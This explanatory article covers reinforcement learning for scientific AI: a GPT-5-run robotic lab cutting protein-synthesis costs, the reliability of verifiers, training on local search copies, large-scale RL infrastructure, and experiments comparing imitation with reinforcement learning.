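OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. GPT-5's task was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that a good biological experiment is hard to design and hard to verify. The team therefore chose a protein that glows green, because a mixture's brightness shows how much of the protein it has produced.

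GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that each plate had 384 small wells and tested 78 mixtures in four copies each, alongside standards and controls. A program first rejected designs the robots could not carry out. The robots then combined the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours at 30 °C, measured the glow and sent the results back to GPT-5. The program missed some flawed designs, including one in which GPT-5 made room for extra ingredients by setting the water volume to a negative number, but Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only 2 of 480 plates.

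OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports tests of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

Measurements of copies of the same mixture at first varied by more than 40%, but the typical variation fell to 17% after the team changed some of the stock solutions. With four copies of each mixture, that leaves an uncertainty of about 8.5% in each mixture's average and 12% in the difference between two mixtures. A 5% improvement would be too small to detect reliably. For a 10% improvement to be twice the uncertainty in the difference, the robots would have to make about 23 copies of each mixture.

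The result also depended on the container. GPT-5 searched mainly in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The winning recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes and 0.29 in plates. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, it had the lowest cost in tubes and the lowest yield in plates. If plate yield had been the only reward, training would have favoured the other five.

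Brightness also measures only one protein. When the team used another of the top recipes to make twelve other proteins, a standard gel test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem in a project that designs short DNA strands to bind chosen molecules and tests about 1,000 of them per round. Tests against several targets at once showed that some designs succeeded because of motifs that stick to many things. Those designs would have scored highly if only binding to the intended target had been measured.

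In the first three rounds of the protein project, another language model playing a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs continued to fall in two later rounds without scoring. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it gives little reason to replace the experiment with a grading model.

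It is also hard to say how much GPT-5 learned from the results. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the previous record. The team had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract.

Smith and colleagues added the results to GPT-5's context before each new round. They report no training of the model's weights, although they describe the data as plentiful enough to support reinforcement learning. In the terms used here, the project was therefore repeated experimentation by a fixed policy. In a new session, GPT-5 would lose anything it had worked out from the results unless someone supplied the data again.

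ether0's training suggests why the team might have preferred this approach. Its final stage scored 3,072 answers per step for 434 steps, or about 1.3 million answers in four days. At that rate, 36,000 measurements would last fewer than 12 steps, and fewer still if each plate counted as one attempt. A model that reads the results in its context can also get more information from each one, because it sees which ingredients went into every mixture instead of receiving a single reward for the whole plate.

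### Degrees of verifiability

In science, the rewards from programs and measurements that developers often call "verifiable" vary widely. A question may have several correct answers, or too little information to identify a single one. In one task, ether0 has to work out the structure of a natural compound from its formula and some background about the organism that makes it, which usually leaves several possibilities. The verifier therefore accepts any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the real one. This is the number of structural features the two molecules share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each has 40 features and they share 33, the similarity is 33/47, or just over 0.70, and the answer passes even though it is a different molecule. The threshold is a compromise between rejecting reasonable answers and accepting worse chemistry.

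Reference values can also be revised or uncertain. In the previous record for protein synthesis, the chemicals cost $55 per gram according to the first version of the paper and $60 according to the final one. GPT-5's $26 is 53% below the first figure and 57% below the second. The 40% saving in total cost depends on the earlier team's yield, which was 2.39 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 0.28. The saving would be 33% if the true yield were one standard deviation higher and 47% if it were one standard deviation lower.

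Some correct answers change over time, even if the original answer was right. A reaction that fails ether0's check because one ingredient isn't on sale will pass once a supplier adds that ingredient to the catalogue. A new paper can change the answer to a literature question. A developer can keep the answers fixed by freezing the catalogue or the collection of papers, but the task will then reward answers that gradually go out of date.

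Verifier errors do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose that a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If half of the model's attempts are good, 95% of the attempts it accepts are good too. If only 1% are good, the share falls to 16%:

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16

The model would then learn mostly from mistakes. This supports strict checks like ether0's when good answers are rare, even though *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* shows why strictness is a drawback in a search for discoveries. Missing some good answers is acceptable in training if the model will produce more of them, but a verifier that screens candidate discoveries may have only one chance to catch a good one.

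### Replacing live tools with a local copy

Tools can cost more than the verifier. A model that researches questions on the web may make hundreds of searches in one rollout, each with a fee and a delay. Search companies also limit how many requests they accept. *DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained on live search and stored the results to avoid repeating requests. For its successor, released in December 2026, Ai2 moved the searches to a local collection of documents.

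Chen, Faria and colleagues built these environments automatically in *DR Tulu 2*. Their method starts with a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as company names or user questions. A research agent explores the documents from each seed, then writes a question and a verifier based on what it found. The system then simulates the searches a model might make while answering and downloads the resulting web pages once. Training uses only this stored collection. The team built three environments this way, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature.

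Training on a local copy instead of live search cut the average time a rollout spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds to 0.8, and the bill for search services from $4,548 to $17.52. It did not reduce accuracy on the live web, which was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on live search and 38.2% after training on the local copy.

With the same questions, the expanded document collection worked better than a fixed one such as Wikipedia. A weaker search engine also produced a better model than a stronger one, apparently because the model learned to keep searching when the first results were poor.

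Other teams have found that models can pick up habits specific to a simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared training on simulated and live search, and simulation scored slightly higher, 50.3% against 45.6%. But the simulated search results omitted details by design, so the model trained on them learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt, while the model trained on live search dropped to 1.5. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) tries to prevent this overfitting by randomly varying the quality of search results during training.

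Search is unusually well suited to simulation, because a stored web page contains the same text as the original. A simulated chemical reaction or protein is an approximation, and storing more data locally doesn't remove its errors. DR Tulu 2 therefore shows that a model can practise searching the literature cheaply and without loss, but it is much weaker evidence that practice in a physics or chemistry simulator will carry over to the laboratory.

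## Running the training with large amounts of compute

Once there is an environment and a verifier, training repeats a cycle of attempts, scores and updates hundreds or thousands of times. Most of the difficulty in a large run is keeping thousands of processors busy without letting errors into the updates.

### The size of a run

"High-compute" has no agreed threshold, and published runs differ by a factor of several thousand. At the small end, *Glasseek* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information. The run had 100 updates, each with 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task, or 12,800 rollouts in all. It took about 1,536 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), compared with 240 for the imitation stage before it. For the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), imitation took more compute than reinforcement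 learning, about 17,205 GPU-hours compared with 763.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without a warm start, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), this was 3.75% of the compute used for its pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

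Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger batch. Each update of the 1.02-trillion-parameter Pro model used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts. A rollout averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million, of which 43.8% went to generating rollouts, 43.5% to training and 12.7% to grading.

The token counts allow a rough estimate of reinforcement learning's share of the training cost. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, and its pre-training covered 30 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The research organisation Epoch AI converts operations to GPU-hours by assuming that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a processor's peak speed, which gives 6 to 14 million hours on Nvidia's H800. At an assumed $2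 per hour, pre-training cost $12 million to $28 million, and reinforcement learning accounts for about 8% to 18% of the combined cost.

Reinforcement learning may account for over half of the compute used to train Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks, including trial runs and a final distillation stage. At the peak, 8,576 GPUs generated rollouts and 1,920 trained the model. If all of them ran for the full four weeks, they used 7 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI's method gives an estimate of 3 to 6 million GPU-hours for Beam's pre-training, but on the H800, a slower chip than the ones Reflection used. The 7 million is an upper limit, but reinforcement learning is clearly no longer a small addition to pre-training.

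Reinforcement learning uses hardware less efficiently than pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that it takes about eight operations per parameter for each token, two to generate the token and six to learn from it, which is only a third more than pre-training. But generating text one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle, and Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% of peak speed.

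### One training step

Training uses two programs. The sampler holds a copy of the model and generates rollouts, using the same kind of software that serves a chatbot to its users. The trainer computes the gradient and changes the model's weights (its parameters).

The sampler takes a task and starts a group of rollouts, each in its own copy of the environment. A new turn begins each time a tool returns its output. To avoid reprocessing the whole context at every turn, the sampler stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system from the company RadixArk, explains that this works only if every turn of a rollout goes to the machine that holds its cache. Even with good caching, tool outputs add a lot of new input to process. For much of Beam's run, the samplers processed more new input tokens than they generated.

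Once a group's rollouts have their scores and advantages, the trainer minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ · log π(yᵢ,ₜ | everything before it)

where i runs over the rollouts and t only over the tokens that the model wrote. N is the number of those tokens. The sum leaves out tool outputs, which *K2-Horizon* (2026) calls "environment tokens". In the PubChem example, the identifier 612298 appears twice. It has no term in the loss where the database returned it, but it does where the model copied it into the second call.

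Teams adjust this recipe in small ways. Xiaomi's system filters out groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, since their advantages are all zero. Cursor, which makes a code editor, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation when it trained the model in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). That division can make a trivial difference in reward count as much as the difference between success and failure. Under GRPO, two rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two correct rollouts with rewards of 0.999 and 1.001, which might differ only in length.

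After each update, the sampler needs the new weights. Beam's samplers copied them straight from the trainer's memory, which is faster than saving and reloading a file. In a test of Miles with a 744-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, the median step took 263 seconds.

### Why sampling and training overlap

In the simplest schedule, the sampler finishes the whole batch, the trainer updates the model, and the sampler starts again. This works when all rollouts take about the same time, but tools make the times very uneven. In Beam's run, the median rollout took 12 minutes and about 2% took more than an hour. A batch of 1,000 such rollouts would contain about 20 of the slow ones, so it would almost certainly take more than an hour to finish. Half of the rollouts would be finished after 12 minutes, leaving their share of the hardware idle for at least another 48. In about one in five of Beam's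 steps, the slowest rollout took more than six hours.

Large runs put the sampler and the trainer on separate GPUs and keep both running all the time. The sampler starts a new rollout as soon as it has room, finished groups of rollouts go into a buffer, and the trainer takes a batch from the buffer whenever it is ready. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports that training web-browsing models this way, while also handling screenshots more efficiently, was 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as using the best earlier open system.

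The trainer may update the model many times during a long rollout, so some of the training data come from older versions of the model. Beam's samplers switched to the new weights in the middle of a rollout, which made its later tokens fresher but meant that a single rollout contained tokens from several versions. The tokens were five versions old on average by the time the trainer used them. Most of the delay came from differences in how long rollouts of the same task took, because GRPO cannot compute an advantage until the whole group has finished.

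Miles measures a group's staleness from its oldest token and can discard groups that exceed a limit. Beam's system discards any rollout that runs past a deadline. This could be a drawback in scientific work, because a model never gets a reward for a strategy whose simulation takes longer than the deadline. Overlapping also skews the first batches. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that short rollouts finish first, so training on rollouts in order of arrival may teach the model a false connection between length and reward.

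### Correcting for stale data

The policy gradient is an average over rollouts from the current model. An average over an older model's rollouts is a different quantity, but weighting each rollout by the ratio of its two probabilities corrects it:

Σ π_old(y) · [π_new(y) / π_old(y)] · f(y) = Σ π_new(y) · f(y)

The sums run over all possible rollouts y, f is whatever we want to average, and the fraction in brackets is the *importance weight*.

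Suppose the old version of the model ran a simulation in 20% of its attempts, and the current version does so in 30%. Attempts with a simulation succeed 80% of the time, and the others 40%. Of 100 old attempts, the 20 with a simulation each get a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and the other 80 each get 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. The weighted counts are 30 and 70, as they would be for the current version. Weighting raises the estimated success rate from 48% to 52%, which is the current version's true rate.

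Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size, a common measure of this, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100²/106.25, so the 100 old rollouts give about as precise an estimate as 94 fresh ones.

This method breaks down for long rollouts, because the weight of a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens is just 0.1% more likely under the new version, the product is about 22,000, and a single rollout can dominate the batch. Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio,

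ρₜ = π_trainer(yₜ | context) / π_sampler(yₜ | context)

This corrects for how likely the token is in its context, but not for how likely the current model is to reach that context. The approximation is good only while the two versions of the model are close. In Beam's run, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by 0.0085 on average, so the ratio was typically within 1% of 1.

A few ratios are still extreme, and algorithms limit them in different ways. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, clips them. If the upper limit is 1.2 and a token in a successful rollout has a ratio of 1.5, the token contributes nothing to the gradient. CISPO reduces the ratio to 1.2, so the token still contributes. Clipping therefore prevents the model from learning from the tokens whose probability has risen fastest, which may be why CISPO scored clearly higher when Khatri and colleagues compared the two.

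### When the two programs disagree

The ratio can differ from 1 even when the sampler and the trainer hold identical weights. Each uses code optimised for its own job, so the two add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The model's final layer is particularly sensitive to these differences because it gives every possible token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the two programs round a score in that range to neighbouring values, the token's probability changes by up to about 13%. When Khatri and colleagues switched the final layer to 32-bit numbers in both programs, the pass rate that their training was approaching rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

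The sampling rule can also cause a mismatch. Beam's sampler drops the least likely tokens, which together make up at most 1% of the probability, and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. A trainer that ignored this rule would get the probabilities slightly wrong at almost every token, so Beam's trainer uses the list of allowed tokens that the sampler recorded.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts (unrelated to the human experts whose solutions a model imitates), and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 384 experts in a layer and uses eight for each token. If the eighth- and ninth-highest scores are almost equal, a rounding error can reverse their order, which sends the token through different parameters and turns a tiny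 numerical difference into a large one. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) adds that this problem is hard to separate from staleness, because updates to the weights also change which experts a token goes to.

One remedy is routing replay, which *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes in detail. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates each chosen expert's weight itself, so the router can continue to learn. Reflection used replay and also froze the router's parameters. Just after a restart, when the data was fresh, the KL divergence between Beam's sampler and trainer was 0.000087 per token. During normal running the median was 0.00022, so stale data caused more of the disagreement than the software did.

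With replay, the trainer computes the gradient for a route that the current model might not take. *PR2* (2026) notes that this may prevent experts from learning if they would only become active after later updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) proposes keeping the current routing instead and discarding the responses whose routing has changed the most. The large runs have used replay despite these objections.

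### How scores rise with compute

Before Khatri and colleagues, nobody had a reliable way to tell from a small experiment which training method would be best in a large one. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They found that the pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the compute C:

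R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, suppose the starting rate is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. With B = 1, the pass rate is 0.4 at 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 at 8,000 and 0.58 at 32,000. With B = 2, it reaches 0.58 at 8,000 GPU-hours instead of 32,000.

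Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the earliest part, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences in ceiling between methods mean little.

| Change to the training | Effect |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers in the final layer | Higher ceiling |
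| CISPO instead of DAPO | Higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| New weights sent to the sampler in mid-rollout | Faster rise, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little effect |
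| 8 to 32 rollouts per task, with the same total | Almost none |

Longer rollouts and larger batches perform worse in short experiments but better in long ones, so a team that tests only at small scale would reject them. Training worked best when the sampler could fall up to eight updates behind the model being trained.

The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than it looks in the table. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put back one old option at a time. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for instance, reduced the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. Apparently, a good recipe has enough safeguards that removing one usually has little effect on the ceiling.

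These experiments used single answers to mathematics problems, with no tools, and the formula assumes that the model and the training data stay the same. Later runs with tools have also kept improving. MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE during its $2.6 million of training, and Reflection saw no sign of a plateau with Beam. But Reflection changed Beam's mixture of tasks five times, adding harder ones late in the run, so its scores do not form a single curve and cannot be used to locate the ceiling. Results also depend on the starting model. When Cursor gave a smaller model varying amounts of extra pre-training on code, the versions that predicted code better also earned more reward after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

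Researchers disagree about how much the extra compute helps. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is about half the first, reinforcement learning would need 100², or 10,000, times as much compute to match the first gain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It adds that ScaleRL's curve has more than twice the slope of GRPO's, so the amount of reinforcement learning compute needed to match a gain from answering with more compute depends heavily on the training method. The second point seems stronger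 to me, because Ord's figure is based on 2024 data and reflects the methods used then.

### Periodic Labs' diffraction run

Rishabh Agarwal, who worked on the scaling study and then joined Periodic Labs, described the company's training at a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. The task in his slides, *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, 2026), is to identify crystal phases from X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. Each phase therefore has its own pattern of peaks. A sample from a new synthesis often contains several phases, and the model has to work out which ones from their overlapping patterns.

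Periodic's larger aim is to find recipes for new superconductors. Agarwal presents discovery as limited partly by the number of experiments automated laboratories can run and partly by "intelligence", which includes phase identification. The team started with phase identification because it is an important bottleneck and, in Agarwal's words, "(weakly) verifiable". A program can calculate the pattern that a proposed set of phases should produce and compare it with the measurement, but a close match doesn't prove that the answer is right, since different mixtures can have similar patterns. Attempts don't require new experiments, so practising this task takes far fewer resources than practising synthesis.

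The models had over a trillion parameters, and the slides' measurements come from Kimi-K2, a mixture-of-experts model. Agarwal calls the core algorithm simple and the engineering hard. Periodic's system pauses the sampler for each weight update and resumes the unfinished rollouts afterward. Routing replay raised the effective sample size and made training more stable, but added work for the trainer. To handle the remaining mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, the team ignores any token on which the two differ strongly, usually fewer than 0.02% of tokens.

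One source of disagreement between the sampler and the trainer was a bug that made two versions of the same low-level attention code give different outputs. The trainer needs one of these versions to pack several rollouts together. The bug made the KL divergence between sampler and trainer four times as large, and Nvidia was working on a fix at the time of the talk. When this happens, the program keeps running but computes a slightly wrong gradient, so a team that doesn't monitor the divergence could easily blame the algorithm or the task for the poor results.

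Agarwal expects laboratory rewards to strain these methods much more, because simulations and experiments take so long to return a score. In the protein experiments with GPT-5, each plate usually needed 20 hours of incubation. At the 263 seconds per step that Miles achieved, a trainer would make about 270 updates in that time, whereas the best limit in the scaling study allowed data to be only eight updates old. Training directly on experiments will require either algorithms that tolerate far older data or a trainer that sits idle most of the time.

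## Experiments that compare imitation with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs far more hardware and engineering than training on worked solutions, so it is only worth using if it produces a better model. The fairest comparison is to train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with each method, and give both the same test. Few studies of scientific tool use do this. Most change the data or the amount of training along with the method, and some compare different models.

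### Four versions of a chemistry model

Dariani and colleagues came close to a fair test with their ChemToolBench experiments. They compared four versions of each of three open models: untrained, trained by imitation, trained by reinforcement learning, and trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Every version had the same instructions and live tools, and answered the same 200 test questions. GPT-4o-mini then compared each final answer with a reference answer. These are the percentages it accepted:

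| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

Imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models, by 5.5 to 8.5 points. This is partly because the example solutions end with a sentence that gives the complete answer, so imitation teaches the model how to report its results. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this because the reward doesn't depend on the answer.

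The choice of tools is a fairer measure of reinforcement learning, because the reward does depend on it. Dariani and colleagues score it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's calls that belong in the reference chain) and recall (the share of the reference calls that the model made). Imitation still led, but by only 1.4 points on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.3 on Llama. On Qwen3-4B it led by 9.0 points, nearly all of it from recall. The untrained model made 74% of the required calls, compared with 77% after reinforcement learning and 93% after imitation. If none of the five rollouts for a question includes a required call, reinforcement learning has no example of that call to reward, whereas imitation trains on the reference chain, which always includes it.

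Reinforcement learning after imitation improved tool choice in all three models. On Llama, F1 rose from 94.75 to 95.93, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. This is probably because the reward doesn't score the final answer, so a rollout with perfect tool calls reinforces its final sentence even if that sentence is incomplete. Llama can therefore lose the reporting habits it learned by imitation. CheMatAgent, an earlier system whose learned critic does score final answers, reached 72.3% with the same Llama model, although it also searches through many possible tool calls for each question.

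Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each question is worth half a point, so Llama's drop is 11 questions and Qwen-2.5-7B's gain is only 6. Imitation's lead over reinforcement learning is less likely to be chance, because it appears on all three models and totals 42 more correct answers out of 600.

The amount of training also differed, with about 65 updates for imitation and 100 steps at a tenth of the learning rate for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run may have stopped well below the kind of performance ceiling that Khatri and colleagues measured. The combined version had more training than either of the others, and no version used the same amount of extra training for more imitation. The experiment therefore supports imitation when complete solutions exist and the training run is short, but it doesn't show which method would perform better with much more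 compute.

### Practice after imitation

In Aviary, Narayanan and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that solved 1% of the DNA cloning questions. Training it to imitate 2,841 correct rollouts from a larger model produced a large initial gain, and eight rounds of expert iteration added another 14 percentage points.

The literature questions were easier for the untrained model, which got 30% of them right. Training on 430 examples produced most of the improvement. Expert iteration raised the score only a little further, to 72%, even though the team made the model practise most on the questions it failed most often. The test set had 49 questions, so each one was worth about two percentage points.

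These results don't isolate the effect of practice, because expert iteration also gave the model more training time and more examples. The team didn't test how well the model would have done with the same training time and more solutions from the larger model. The cloning model did better on its training questions than on the test questions, so it had partly overfitted.

Taking a majority vote among 32 attempts added about 20 points on both tests, more than expert iteration added on either. With voting, the small model beat a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent on the cloning questions, using the same tools at about a hundredth of the cost. Claude stayed ahead on the literature questions when majority voting was used for both models.

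The ether0 project alternated the two methods. Narayanan and colleagues started with the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral-Small and trained it in four stages:

1. The model imitated 14,021 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, which Mistral-Small had shortened. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many categories. The team kept its wrong answers, because this stage only had to teach the model to reason at length and write molecules in the right format.
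2. Seven copies of the model each practised one group of related tasks with reinforcement learning.
3. One model imitated 186,010 correct responses that the seven specialists had produced during their training.
4. That model practised all the tasks together with reinforcement learning.

Accuracy rose substantially on every task in the second stage, often from a very low starting point. In the third stage, the single model learned most of the specialists' skills but lost some accuracy on tasks such as changing a molecule's solubility. It regained that accuracy in the fourth stage, and the final model matched or beat the specialists.

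No version of ether0 was trained only by imitation, and R1 would have been a poor source of examples for one because it could rarely solve the problems. ether0 therefore illustrates how reinforcement learning has most to offer when there is no capable teacher. Once the specialist models had found correct solutions, imitation was a practical way to combine their skills.

ether0 also needed far less chemistry data than the Molecular Transformer, which it beat by 70% to 64.1% at predicting reaction products. It had seen 46,000 training problems, while the Molecular Transformer had learned from almost 480,000 reactions by ordinary supervised training. When the ether0 team retrained the Molecular Transformer from scratch on their own set of about 60,000 reactions, it stayed below 30%, a level ether0 had passed after a tenth of the data.

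This comparison is weak evidence about the training method, because ether0 began with Mistral-Small, a large language model already trained on a great deal of text, probably including chemistry. The retrained Molecular Transformer learned only from 60,000 reactions. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require training Mistral-Small to imitate the same reactions.

ether0 also lost its ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation, which the team attributes to intensive reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than imitation, but their runs were much smaller. ether0's stages of imitation may have contributed to the loss as well.

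### Protein design with good and bad examples

*AgentPLM* (Rahman and Rahman, 2026) compared imitation with a method that also learns from failures. Its model is based on ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter protein language model that writes amino acids instead of words. Partway through a sequence, the model can call programs that predict the protein's structure, its stability or how strongly it binds to a target, and use the results to choose the next amino acids.

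The training data came from the original model, which generated 1,000 sequences for each task. The team ranked them with the prediction programs and paired sequences from the top 10% with sequences from the bottom 10%. Training began with the top sequences alone, then used the pairs to raise the probability of the better sequence in each pair relative to the worse one. The imitation version learned only from the top sequences.

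| Version | Average gain in melting temperature | Antibody hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad sequences, with tools | 7.64 °C | 52.4% |
| Good sequences only, with tools | 6.18 °C | 38.7% |
| Good and bad sequences, without tools | 5.31 °C | 28.2% |

Learning from the bad sequences improved results by about 1.5 °C and 14 percentage points. More imitation training would probably not have closed the gap, since the imitation version had levelled off at around 6.1 °C. The temperature difference is less certain than it looks in the table, because the standard deviation between training runs was almost 1 °C. Tools made a bigger difference than the training method on both tasks.

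Rahman and Rahman's method is not on-policy reinforcement learning, although they present it as training an agent's policy. The pairs come from the original model and stay the same throughout, so the model never learns from its own later attempts. They also added the tool calls to the training data afterwards, at points where the programs' output would have been informative. The experiment therefore measures the value of contrasting good designs with bad ones, but doesn't show how much fresh rollouts would add.

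The study ranked its training sequences with the same programs it lists for judging stability and binding, and it reports no laboratory tests of the designs. The larger gains may therefore come partly from learning what these programs score highly.

### Better examples for imitation

Imitation can also teach a model to recover from errors if the examples contain errors. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SciAgentGym*. They built an environment with 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and a program that uses it to generate examples.

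The program first works out which tools can follow one another. For instance, a tool that returns a molecular structure can be followed by one that takes a structure as input. It then picks a chain of compatible tools, runs them and has a language model write a question that the chain answers. If a call fails, the program corrects the inputs and retries the same tool. The example then includes the failed call, the error message and the successful retry.

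Shen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 11,074 of these examples and tested it on 259 tasks:

| Training examples | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Scientific tools, with errors and corrections | 30.1% |
| Scientific tools, without errors | 26.6% |
| Non-scientific tools | 18.5% |

The full set of examples raised the score by 6.7 points, enough to overtake a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The gain was largest on tasks of eight or more steps, where the success rate rose from 7.0% to 20.3%. The success rate barely changed on tasks of three steps or fewer. This pattern is consistent with the idea that practice at correcting errors helped.

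Errors and corrections account for 3.5 of the 6.7 points, or about nine tasks. Nine is a small number to base a conclusion on, and in materials science the model did better without the errors and corrections. The corrections always retry the same tool, so a model can learn from them to fix a misspelled argument, but not to switch from an unsuitable simulation to a different one.

Training on examples of web search, file operations and calendars lowered the model's score by 4.9 points compared with no training. Training on one science helped with others: examples from chemistry alone raised the life sciences score from 24.1% to 31.2%. Whether imitation helps or harms can therefore depend on the content of the examples. SciAgentGym did not train a model with reinforcement learning, so its results don't show whether practice in the same environment would have worked better.

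### Unfamiliar tasks

A score on questions that resemble the training set may not show how well a model will handle a new problem. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle new problems by changing the rules after training. In one task, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions state the new rule.

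For example, a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 make 24 under the training rule because 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24. Under the new rule, the king counts as 13, so the same sum gives 27 and the model needs another solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8/4. To find one, it must have learned to calculate with the stated values instead of treating every king as a 10.

The second task is finding a route through a city. The model trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and is then tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of both tasks, replacing black cards with red ones and New York with other cities. They started with one version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B that already had some imitation training, then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same amount of compute for the tests with changed rules.

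| Change in the test | Shared starting point | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

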